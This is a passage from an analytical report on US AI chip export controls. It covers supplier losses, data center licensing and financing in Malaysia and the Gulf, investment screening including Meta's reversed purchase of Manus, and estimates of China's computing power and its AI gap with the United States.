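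The affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 percent relative to what market movements would predict, an average loss of $857 million in market value per supplier and about $130 billion in total. Bank lending to them, their profitability and their employment also fell. They became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones the controls did not cover, and the researchers found no evidence that they made up for this by moving their business to the United States or friendly countries.

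The study's most useful finding is that suppliers lost customers the government had not restricted. This suggests that suppliers react to the risk of future restrictions as well as to current rules, much as the example above would predict. The share price figure needs more caution because it measures the losses investors expected, not firms' actual losses. The study covers restrictions on particular Chinese customers, mostly before the AI boom, so its averages may not apply to a company that can sell every advanced chip it makes to other buyers.

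In 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank with technology companies among its funders, estimated that losing all sales to China would cost American chip companies about $77 billion in the first year and reduce their research spending by about a quarter. The estimate models a hypothetical scenario, and the result depends on the assumption that companies cut research when they lose revenue.

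### Whether lost sales weaken research

Nvidia's accounts so far give little support to an argument suppliers often make, that sales to China pay for research and that the United States will eventually lose its lead without them. In the October quarter of 2023, when BIS restricted the A800 and H800, the company's revenue was $18.1 billion, according to Morningstar. Three years later it was more than six times as high. Nvidia spent $13.4 billion on research and development in the six months to July 2026, 62 percent more than a year earlier, mainly because it used more computing power and paid more in salaries and share awards.

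Nvidia might have spent even more on research with full access to China. Jensen Huang estimated in 2025 that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion a year. If Nvidia won all of that and devoted the usual 7.5 percent of revenue to research, it would spend an extra $3.75 billion a year, about 13 percent above its current rate. That is a substantial increase, but Nvidia does not lack money for research. In the October quarter it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, about four times its research spending in the previous quarter.

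A lasting ban on sales to China is more likely to shrink a supplier's research budget when the supplier has fewer customers elsewhere. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines, made more than a third of its sales in China in its 2024 fiscal year. It could not quickly replace those customers because new chip factories take years to build.

Nvidia's better argument concerns its software. It says its absence from China has helped competitors attract developers and customers, and that some buyers outside China have begun redesigning their products without American chips so that the controls don't apply to them. Public companies have a legal incentive to list every possible risk in their filings, and Nvidia doesn't put a figure on this one. But its current growth doesn't disprove the claim, because a developer who learns to program Huawei's chips today may not affect Nvidia's sales until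 several years from now, when that developer chooses the hardware for a data center in Brazil or Indonesia.

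## Planning investments and partnerships around the rules

Before building a data center, its owners have to judge whether the rules will keep allowing the site's chips and tenants until they have repaid the loans that usually pay for it. Those loans depend on years of future rent, and the owners cannot move the data center if the rules change, whereas a supplier that loses a market can send its next H200 to another country.

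Suppose a developer wants to build a 50-megawatt data center in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, fill it with H100s and rent out the computing power. At 13 kilowatts per eight-chip server, the site could run about 30,750 chips, which would cost $1.23 billion at $40,000 each.

### Choosing a country and an owner

Whether the chips need a licence depends on where they are and who owns the operator. The table leaves out Chinese-owned operators, which need a licence anywhere outside the United States.

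| Location | Operator with a local owner | Operator with an American parent |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil | Licence | No licence, but a duty to report to BIS |
| United Arab Emirates | Licence, except for the government and two named companies | No licence for eight named companies |
| Saudi Arabia | Licence | Licence |
| Japan | No licence | No licence |

In all these places, an operator also needs a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

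A Malaysian developer could therefore get chips into the building sooner by selling control to an American company or leasing the space to one. Under such a lease, called colocation, the landlord provides space, power and cooling, and the tenant installs its own servers. Colocation accounts for 84 percent of data centers in ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, according to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026).

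An American private equity fund might also qualify as the parent, but the advantage would end if the fund sold the operator to a Singaporean buyer, for example, because later chip orders would need licences. Buyers from outside the United States therefore have a reason to offer less. According to Garcia Herrero, American private equity funds own four of the region's ten largest operators and are considering selling all four.

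A developer that chooses an American partner to avoid one US restriction could run into another. In November President Trump announced a move to restrict US companies from building data centers overseas. Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026) cites an estimate by Kenanga Research, a Malaysian research house, that the largest American cloud companies could bring home about 36 percent of their overseas capacity. Kenanga put the effect at about 10 percent of Malaysia's planned capacity, which implies that these companies account for roughly 28 percent of that planned capacity. The government has not settled the details, and Kenanga expects them to become clearer in 2027.

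### What Malaysia and Singapore require

Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips, but since July 2025 it has required a permit to export US chips (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). The owner must notify the authorities at least 30 days before the chips leave. The developer in Johor would need the permit to sell old chips abroad or move them to a sister site in Jakarta, and it should keep spare servers on site in case a repair in Singapore has to wait a month.

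The permit gives Malaysian customs officers their own legal ground for stopping a shipment to China. It does not apply to a chip that stays in Johor while a developer in Shanghai rents it. Malaysian rules also do not require data centers to disclose their end users, according to Teoh. The trade minister said on 12 November that the government was considering a law to monitor data centers and their use of chips (AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)).

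After BIS announced the remote-access rule, the minister told operators to comply with it, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he also asked Washington for clarification and planned to notify all 117 approved data center projects once he had the official requirements.

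On 24 November, after BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, the Malaysian government decided to advise data centre operators not to host the seven companies, lease space to them or provide them with services, Tan (2026) reports in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. This advice is broader than the American rule, which restricts supplies of items subject to the EAR but does not by itself forbid a Malaysian landlord from leasing an empty hall to a listed company. The ministry also pointed out that PT Megaspeed International, which BIS had listed under Malaysia, was not a Malaysian company. It is Indonesian, so a landlord that screens only by country could miss it.

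Singapore has relied on its fraud laws and on cooperation with US investigators. It also limits new data centers because land and power are scarce, which is one reason so many developers went to Johor. Singapore and Malaysia had both benefited from what *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) calls a professed neutrality between Washington and Beijing. That neutrality is harder to maintain when an American operator in Johor can get chips without a licence and a Chinese tenant nearby may have to leave.

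### Choosing tenants and chips

A data center can rent up to 757 H100s to Chinese customers without a licence. That is about 2.5 percent of the chips at the Johor site, so a Chinese company could not be a major tenant without BIS's permission. Nvidia separately requires its cloud partners to keep Chinese customers to 49 percent of their business, according to Teoh. If the developer measured that share in chips, it could rent about 15,000 H100s to Chinese customers and still meet Nvidia's requirement, but that is about 20 times BIS's threshold.

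If the developer leases out halls instead, it should add up the computing power that all its tenants rent to Chinese customers, because no tenant would normally know the others' customers.

A landlord also has to check who will use the chips, not only the company that signs the lease. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data center belonging to the Malaysian conglomerate YTL, according to Tan. A landlord that checked only its tenant would have found a Malaysian company with a Singaporean parent, not Alibaba.

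The developer could serve Chinese customers from a separate hall containing only chips such as the H20, which the limit on renting does not cover. But those customers would get slower machines, and BIS could lower the thresholds later, so the loan should not depend on this hall.

### Putting the risk into the contracts

A data center developer will sign contracts with a chip supplier, tenants, a power company and lenders. Morgan Lewis advises data centers that lease out equipment to agree on how to choose it and on who will give exporters the information and commitments they need for a licence. The contracts should also settle who pays if the licence is never granted.

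The purchase should become binding only when BIS has issued the necessary licences. Otherwise the developer could owe $1.23 billion for chips it cannot receive. The contract needs a deadline, for example nine months, after which either side can withdraw and the developer gets its deposit back. The supplier will object that its chips lose value while it waits. As a reasonable compromise, the supplier could sell them elsewhere after the deadline and charge the developer for any loss up to a fixed amount. The loan should have the same condition, so that the developer doesn't pay interest on money it doesn't need yet.

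**Statements about ownership.** Each tenant should state where it and its ultimate parent are headquartered, repeat the statement before each chip delivery, and give notice before its ownership changes. If the statement is false, the developer should be able to suspend service immediately. The developer still has to check what the tenant tells it.

**Limits on tenants and subletting.** The lease can give each tenant a share of the 757 chips. For example, the developer might let two tenants rent 300 H100s each to Chinese customers and hold back the other 157 as a margin for error. The lease should require tenants to get the developer's consent before subletting. It should also require them to make their customers accept the same limits, disclosure duties and inspections, because otherwise the developer could not enforce its rules against the company using the chips.

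The developer and its lender need audit rights that let them count servers, inspect customer records and see how much computing power each customer uses. They don't need to see the customers' data or models, and tenants will more readily accept a contract that bars such access.

**The right to end or renegotiate.** The November rule gave existing data centers 90 days to obtain a licence for their Chinese customers. Without a licence, a landlord whose lease requires a year's notice could spend the other nine months having to either cut off its tenant and face a claim, or keep serving the tenant and lose future chip supplies. The lease should let the landlord reduce the tenant's capacity at once, negotiate for a fixed period and then terminate. It should also specify whether the tenant gets compensation, since a court may not accept a foreign rule as an excuse for breaking a contract.

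An operator that can end its lease with a tenant also needs a way to end its power contract, or it would still have to pay a penalty for unused power after the tenant had gone. A former project manager interviewed for *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) said that operators in the region may have reserved large amounts of electricity in advance, half of it for Chinese customers. They expected the profit to outweigh any penalty for unused power.

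### What lenders ask

Banks in Malaysia were already hesitating to finance data centers before BIS issued the rule. In mid-November, executives told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for planned data centers had stalled and that they expected delays of up to six months. One investment banker said that without the processors "you can't even offer any compute", and that once the United States starts investigating a company, "no lender will touch you".

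A lender to the Johor project will want to know whether the chips have a licence, who the tenants' ultimate parents are, and how much income the project would lose if the Chinese tenants left. It will also ask whether the leases are enforceable and who would replace those tenants. An analyst quoted by Teoh raised similar questions about YTL. YTL's power company lost an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion, in the week investors tried to work out its exposure to Megaspeed.

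The bank also has to consider its own legal position, because General Prohibition Ten can affect even export loans secured on money that customers owe the borrower, as Morgan Lewis notes. If the developer defaulted on a loan secured on the chips, the bank would normally seize the 30,750 H100s and sell them. In Malaysia, the sale would need a licence unless the buyer qualified for the American exclusion. The bank should therefore assume a slower sale and a lower price than for the same chips in Japan.

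### When a tenant supplies 40 percent of the cash flow

Suppose the data center has a cash flow of 150 a year after operating costs and owes its lender 100 a year. Lenders divide the first figure by the second to get the debt service coverage ratio, which is 1.5 here. A Chinese tenant supplies 40 percent of the cash flow, or 60. If it leaves, the project has:

150 − 60 = 90

The ratio falls to 0.9, and the owners have to find 10 a year to avoid missing payments. If the loan agreement requires a ratio of at least 1.25, the cash flow has to be 125, so they need 35 a year in all.

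The obvious remedy is to find a replacement tenant at a lower rent, but a discount reduces cash flow by a larger percentage than it reduces rent. Suppose the Chinese tenant paid rent of 100 and cost 40 to serve, leaving 60. A new tenant that pays 80 and costs the same to serve leaves 40, so a 20 percent discount cuts the cash flow from that space by a third. The project can still meet its loan terms if the discount is no more than 25 percent. At 50 percent, it has just enough cash to pay its debt.

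A licence would preserve all the income, but a lender shouldn't rely on the average outcome. Cash flow will be 150 with a licence and 90 without one. If the chance of approval is 70 percent, there is a 30 percent chance that the project falls short, even though the expected cash flow of 132 looks comfortable. BIS licences also normally last four years, so a lender making a ten-year loan would have to consider what happens to the tenancy after the licence expires.

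Cutting the Chinese tenant's chips to the number allowed without a licence hardly helps at this size. If the tenant rents 40 percent of the Johor site's chips, or 12,300, cutting it to the permitted 757 would leave less than 4 of the tenant's 60 in cash flow.

The owners could instead borrow less from the start. Keeping a ratio of 1.25 on a cash flow of 90 limits annual debt payments to 72. Over ten years at 7 percent interest, payments of 100 support a loan of about 700, while payments of 72 support one of about 500. The owners would have to contribute the other 200.

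| Case | Cash flow | Debt payments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese tenant stays with a licence | 150 | 100 | 1.50 |
| Tenant leaves and nobody replaces it | 90 | 100 | 0.90 |
| Replacement pays 20 percent less rent | 130 | 100 | 1.30 |
| Replacement pays 50 percent less rent | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Chinese tenant keeps only 757 H100s | 94 | 100 | 0.94 |
| Tenant leaves, but the loan was smaller | 90 | 72 | 1.25 |

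The smaller loan is the safest choice for a new project because it does not depend on BIS or on finding a tenant. If the licence comes, the extra income goes to the owners. For a project that has already borrowed 700, finding a replacement tenant is usually more realistic than raising 200 in cash. American cloud companies are the best candidates in Malaysia because their chips can arrive without a licence. But if many landlords lose Chinese tenants in the same few months, they will compete for the same replacements, and a 20 percent discount may not be enough to attract one.

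### Projects built for Chinese tenants

A single Chinese customer could justify a large purchase. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought 32 racks of Nvidia servers for about $100 million, with the Shanghai developer INF Tech lined up to use them. The same purchase would now need a licence because of both its destination and its intended customer.

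Nobody has reliable figures for how much of the region's capacity serves such customers. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 percent of live capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants, a share that would rise to 63 percent if every unidentified tenant were Chinese. Her estimate for Malaysia and Thailand is above 45 percent, and the industry's figure for Malaysia is about half. Bridge and DayOne, two operators with ties to ByteDance, hold 35 percent of the ten largest operators' capacity.

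Lenders have provided $48 billion in syndicated loans, which several banks share, for data centers in the region since 2023. Southeast Asian banks supplied 31 percent, European banks 19 percent and Chinese banks 12 percent. The Chinese share excludes most of what Chinese banks lend to data center tenants. Fifteen of these banks pledged $18.9 billion to ByteDance, reportedly for data centers in Southeast Asia. ByteDance can repay them from the whole company's income, so they are much better protected than a bank whose loan depends on one building in Johor.

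The former project manager who spoke to Mustaffa thought up to half of the region's signed future capacity might never come into use. That is one person's estimate, and part of that capacity was speculative anyway. Malaysia's 117 approved projects could together draw up to about 23,500 megawatts, nearly 17 times the 1,400 megawatts that industry sources give as current capacity. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) also notes that the industry already faced questions about financing and returns, so the rule does not explain every delay.

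No developer seems to have publicly cancelled a named project because of the rule yet. The documented effects are stalled loans, lower share prices and reviews of existing plans, including deals in Japan, according to Garcia Herrero. Firmer decisions are likely around 17 February 2027, when existing data centers must have licences for Chinese customers above the threshold.

### The Gulf agreements

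Gulf governments negotiated access to chips directly with Washington. Microsoft made this easier in April 2024 by agreeing to invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi (Varma, *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*). Microsoft took a minority stake and a board seat, and the two companies gave the American and Emirati governments security assurances. G42 had already sold investments in China and promised to remove Huawei equipment.

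Microsoft obtained licences for its own data centers in the UAE, but its investment in G42 did not give G42 a right to buy chips. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE and had permission to ship the equivalent of another 60,400.

That month the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Even if each chip had only the lower TPP of a B200, 35,000 chips would have a total TPP of 1.26 billion, about 105 times what a data center can now rent to Chinese customers without a licence. The statement did not list the requirements, and the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommended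 publishing them. Until the department does, a company in another country that wants a similar approval has to guess what to offer.

In July 2026, the United States eased its chip export rules for the UAE but not for Saudi Arabia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) moved the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, a group of close partners. The Emirati government, G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can now receive advanced chips without a licence. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that eight American companies operating in the UAE, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, can do the same. MGX, an Emirati investment company, must still apply for licences, but BIS has promised to review its applications favourably. Saudi Arabia is not in A:5, so Humain still needs licences.

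G42's new status ends in April 2027 unless G42 becomes an American company or BIS approves a new application, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*. Morrison Foerster gives the date as 6 April, which is 270 days after BIS posted the rule on 10 July. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) quotes 10 April from the rule, which is 270 days after 14 July, the date on the Federal Register's page. G42 should plan for the earlier date.

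Microsoft is listed separately, so it would keep its access if G42 lost its status. A bank lending only to G42 lacks that protection and also has to consider opposition in Congress. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the July rule because of reported diversion to China and because, she said, the Emirati royal behind G42 had bought 49 percent of a Trump crypto company. G42's status also does not appear to exempt it from the later limit on renting to Chinese customers, which applies worldwide.

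### American money in Chinese companies

Even if a project complies with every chip control, the law may still forbid someone from investing in it. Since 2 January 2025, the US Treasury has restricted American investment in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum computing or certain AI systems. It bans some investments and requires investors to report others within 30 days of closing.

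For AI developers, the main test is how many computing operations the company used to train its largest model. Treasury bans an investment if the figure is above 10²⁵ and requires notification above 10²³, with stricter treatment of military and surveillance systems. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters in use multiplied by the number of tokens, the pieces of text in the training data. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

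6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

Based on that model alone, an American investor would have had to notify Treasury but could still have invested. Companies with larger models may exceed the ban's threshold. The ban also covers companies that design processors in the stronger controlled tier or make chips with advanced processes.

Leasing a data hall in Johor to a Chinese developer is not an investment in the developer, but forming a joint venture with it to develop models there could be, even though the venture is in Malaysia. The COINS Act wrote the outbound investment programme into law in December 2025 and gave Treasury until March 2027 to write new regulations. The act also tells Treasury to start giving advisory opinions, but Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) noted in May that investors still had no way to obtain one before closing a deal.

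China may also block American investment in its AI companies. InternetUA's *Meta має намір розірвати угоду з Manus на 2 мільярди доларів* (2026) relays reports that leading companies, including Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance, will need government approval before accepting it.

### Foreign money in American companies

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. A 2018 law extended these reviews to some minority stakes in companies with critical technology, important infrastructure or sensitive personal data (Zhou, 2026, *The Meta-Manus deal*).

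Foreign investors can be required to file if the American company's technology would need an export licence to go to their country. The November rule may therefore require more Singaporean investors to file, since controlled chips now generally need a licence to go to Singapore. A Singaporean fund that wants a board seat at an American AI chip designer should check before closing whether it must file.

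Moving G42's headquarters to the United States could satisfy BIS, but CFIUS looks at who controls a company. If G42 bought an American business while its Emirati owners were in control, CFIUS would still treat it as a foreign investor.

The president can order companies to undo small deals too. In January 2026, President Trump ordered HieFo to sell a chip business it had bought from Emcore in New Jersey for about $3 million, after finding that a Chinese citizen controlled HieFo. The deal had closed in 2024, more than a year and a half earlier.

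### Meta's purchase of Manus

China used a similar power against Meta over its purchase of Manus, which makes AI agents that carry out tasks such as research and coding. Manus's Chinese founders moved the business to Singapore in 2025, dissolved the original Chinese entity and raised American money. Meta bought it that December for about $2 billion.

On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's state planning agency, prohibited Meta's $2 billion acquisition of the AI firm Manus in a one-line notice (Bloomberg Law, *China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus*, 2026). O'Melveny notes that the order referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular company, which suggests that officials looked past the offshore structure to the business behind it.

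The NDRC gave no reasons, so lawyers have had to infer them. Zhou thinks the agency was worried about losing technology, data and skilled staff, and that China's technology export controls were part of the problem. Morgan Lewis observes that the export list does not specifically cover AI agents or large language models. The firm argues that officials chose the investment review because it has a broader standard and lets them reverse a completed deal. Morgan Lewis better explains why officials chose that review, though they may have shared all of Zhou's concerns.

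Meta complied with China's order to reverse the Manus deal. From the start of June, it barred Manus staff from its internal data systems and told its own employees to stop using Manus for company projects (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). The founders were trying to raise $1 billion for a buyback, and Mullick (2026, *Meta faces $2 billion buyback as China orders reversal*) reported a $2 billion plan by the original investors. On 11 August, Manus announced that it would become independent again and warned that some users might lose data (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*). The final price does not appear to be public.

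The case shows that a company with Chinese founders can struggle to satisfy both American and Chinese regulators. American investors want such a company to leave China so that the outbound rules don't apply, and may require it to relocate staff and stop serving Chinese customers. Chinese officials can treat those same steps as an attempt to take technology out of the country. If they then block a sale, American regulators have evidence that the company is still under Chinese authority. Morgan Lewis thinks no restructuring can fully satisfy both sides. That may be too strong for a company whose founders and buyer have few remaining ties to China, since the law firm also says China's ability to enforce an order depends on those ties. Meta had good reason to obey because it buys parts from Chinese suppliers and earns advertising revenue from Chinese exporters.

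A buyer can make Chinese clearance a condition of closing, as it would a BIS licence. Zhou lists review stages of 15, 30 and 60 working days, and Morgan Lewis adds a possible extension of another 60, so a review could take 165 working days, or nearly eight months. That is a long wait for a start-up, but a buyer that files before closing will have its answer before it merges the two companies' staff and data. Minority investors may also need clearance, because under the Chinese rules "control" can include material influence over a company's staff, finances or technology.

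## Whether the controls work

The costs of the controls include stalled loans in Johor and unsold chips at Nvidia. The benefit to the United States depends on three questions that people often conflate: whether the controls leave Chinese developers with less computing power than they would otherwise have, whether that shortage slows their AI development, and whether the delay is worth the cost to the United States and its partners.

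To measure how the controls have affected China's computing power, researchers would have to compare its stock of chips with what it would have bought freely. To judge the effect on AI, they could start with the gap between American and Chinese models, but they would also have to separate the effect of the chip shortage from differences in money and talent. Deciding whether the controls are worth their cost would require putting a value on a delay of some months, and nobody has a good way to do that.

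### China's stock of computing power

The most detailed public count of China's compute is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in April 2026. It converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing the chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's.

| Source | Median, in H100-equivalents | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Company filings and sales estimates |
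| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million | Simulation based on press reports and prosecutions |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Company reports and shipment estimates |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Simulation based on known clusters, plus an allowance for unknown ones |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

The total is about a seventh of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. A colleague working separately estimated how much computing power China's AI industry would need and also arrived at about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk says the second method involved more guesswork, so the close match may be partly luck.

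About 86 percent of the computing power China legally obtained from abroad arrived after the controls began, mostly in H20 and H800 chips. Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C account for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made total, but many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, so the total overstates domestic production.

The smuggling figure may be too low. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, gives a median estimate of 660,000 through 2025. This is higher mainly because the paper assumes that more of the smuggled chips were Nvidia's newer Blackwells. Using that estimate would raise ChinaTalk's total to about 3 million.

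Renting is the largest source of China's computing power and the least certain. Chinese companies seem able to use rented chips for large-scale training, since Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained models in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk's analyst doubted this because of network delays, but the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other inside one data center. If rented chips can be used this way, the November 2026 remote-access rule targets more than a third of China's usable computing power.

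*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports an official Chinese count that put national computing capacity at 788 billion billion 16-bit operations per second in June 2025, equivalent to about 800,000 H100s. That is well below ChinaTalk's figure for chips inside China, but the official count is several months older and may miss smuggled chips.

None of these figures shows how much computing power China would have had without the controls. Jensen Huang's estimate that China could be a $50 billion-a-year market gives a rough idea. At $40,000 a chip, that would buy 1.25 million chips a year. If all of them were B200s, they would equal about 2.8 million H100s, so China could add as much computing power in one year as ChinaTalk thinks it has in total. Huang had reason to give a high figure, and Beijing now limits imports itself. But even half that amount would have made a large difference,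 so the controls have very probably reduced China's computing power.

### What Chinese chip makers can produce

In a September 2026 study, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips that year and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so the gap in computing power is far larger. Huawei's output would amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. Still, Huawei's estimated output for 2026 alone nearly equals ChinaTalk's estimate for everything Chinese companies had made before.

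Huawei's best current chip, the Ascend 950DT, has about half the 8-bit speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. One reason is that SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

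Memory is the tighter limit for now. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before BIS restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips that year will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, while half will use a slower type of memory. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

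Other Chinese makers are much smaller. By ChinaTalk's count, Alibaba's chip unit had sold about 470,000 chips, equivalent to only 70,500 H100s. Cambricon's 170,000 chips are equivalent to about 44,000 H100s.

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Liao, in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment*, therefore argues that analysts should compare whole systems. Huawei's next system will connect up to 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack connects 72. Epoch AI agrees that Huawei is most competitive at connecting chips, but notes that Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how well such a large system performs. Connecting chips also does not increase the number Huawei has. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest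 AI data center, in Tennessee.

Software has been a further obstacle. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia's after Huawei's engineers could not get a training run to finish. There have been signs of progress since then. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim discussed in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has told investors that he wants to train on more domestic chips and expects Huawei to start delivering them as early as the last quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

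The production figures do not support a Huawei executive's stronger claim, made in 2025, that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions (Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*).

### The gap between American and Chinese models

The best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to an Epoch AI index that combines many tests. The gap ranged from four to 14 months in data through early 2026.

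Later measurements disagree, partly because they use different tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, found DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind, although DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. On a mathematics contest whose questions are public, V4 Pro scored 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, V4 Pro scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. A test can't show much difference between two models that both score close to full marks. Developers may also have trained on public questions.

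CAISI also reported that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests the agency may have a political agenda, and cites an independent index on which the gap had stayed about the same. In CAISI's favour, it chose its tests before seeing the results.

Results published in July 2026 were mixed on whether China had caught up with America in AI, though many people thought it had. On 16 July Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models in one set of coding tests, and Axios titled its article *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the performance gap had fallen to a record low of 6 percent in June (ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)). On the same day, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment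 of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In their simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent. Two months later, no Chinese model was in the top ten of the index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that the best Chinese model scored 18 points below the leader, compared with four points below in January. The January gap and the later one aren't fully comparable, because the company had since given more weight to private questions and complex tasks. But the gap also grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month of new releases, as the top American score rose by seven points and the top Chinese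 score by one.

The gap therefore changes with release dates, and a single month's figure can overstate or understate it. A lag of roughly four to eight months fits most of the measurements up to the summer of 2026. The December scores suggest that the lag has grown since, although a score in points does not convert precisely into months.

### What Chinese developers say about shortages

DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in July that China trailed the US in AI by six to 18 months, mainly because it lacked computing power, not talent (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). In November DeepSeek reportedly began cutting off long conversations and limiting daily use for people who don't pay (Lim, 2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*). After BIS issued the remote-access rule, Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion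 plans (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back*).

Executives may blame chips for problems that have other causes, and a company seeking investment has reason to say that money for computing power would solve them. DeepSeek's limits on use are better evidence of a shortage because they drove users away. But popular American services also limit free use, so the limits alone don't prove that export controls caused the shortage.

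### What the models can and cannot prove

DeepSeek's cheap, capable models do not prove that the controls failed, although people often cite them as proof. A company short of chips has a strong reason to use them efficiently, so one would also expect efficient models if the controls worked. A rival with more chips can copy a published method and apply it on a larger scale. DeepSeek also trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, so V3 is better evidence that the first thresholds were too loose than that denying chips makes no difference.

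Catching up with the leading developers also costs less than leading, because a developer can train its model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, and skip ideas that others have tried without success. But the cost of one training run does not include the experiments before it or the computing power needed to serve millions of users afterwards. A shortage of computing power is likely to do the most damage to those two activities. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that in 2025 the American developer Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu, two leading Chinese developers, combined.

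That difference in spending is also why a persistent gap does not prove that the controls succeeded. American companies led before October 2022, and they have more money. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Even with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips, they would have struggled to buy as many as their American rivals. Huxiu gives other possible reasons for the wider gap in December, including American developers' efforts to prevent distillation and their growing use of AI in their own research.

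A better test would compare Chinese developers with similarly funded ones in Europe or elsewhere that can buy chips without restriction. If the Chinese companies fell further behind the frontier than the others did, the controls would be a more likely cause. No such comparison appears to have been published. For now, the best evidence that the controls slow Chinese AI is indirect: more computing power generally produces better models, China has less of it than it would have bought, and Liang, who has to work with the shortage, calls it the main problem. The controls probably do slow Chinese AI, but nobody can say how many months of the gap they explain.

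### The case for keeping the controls strict

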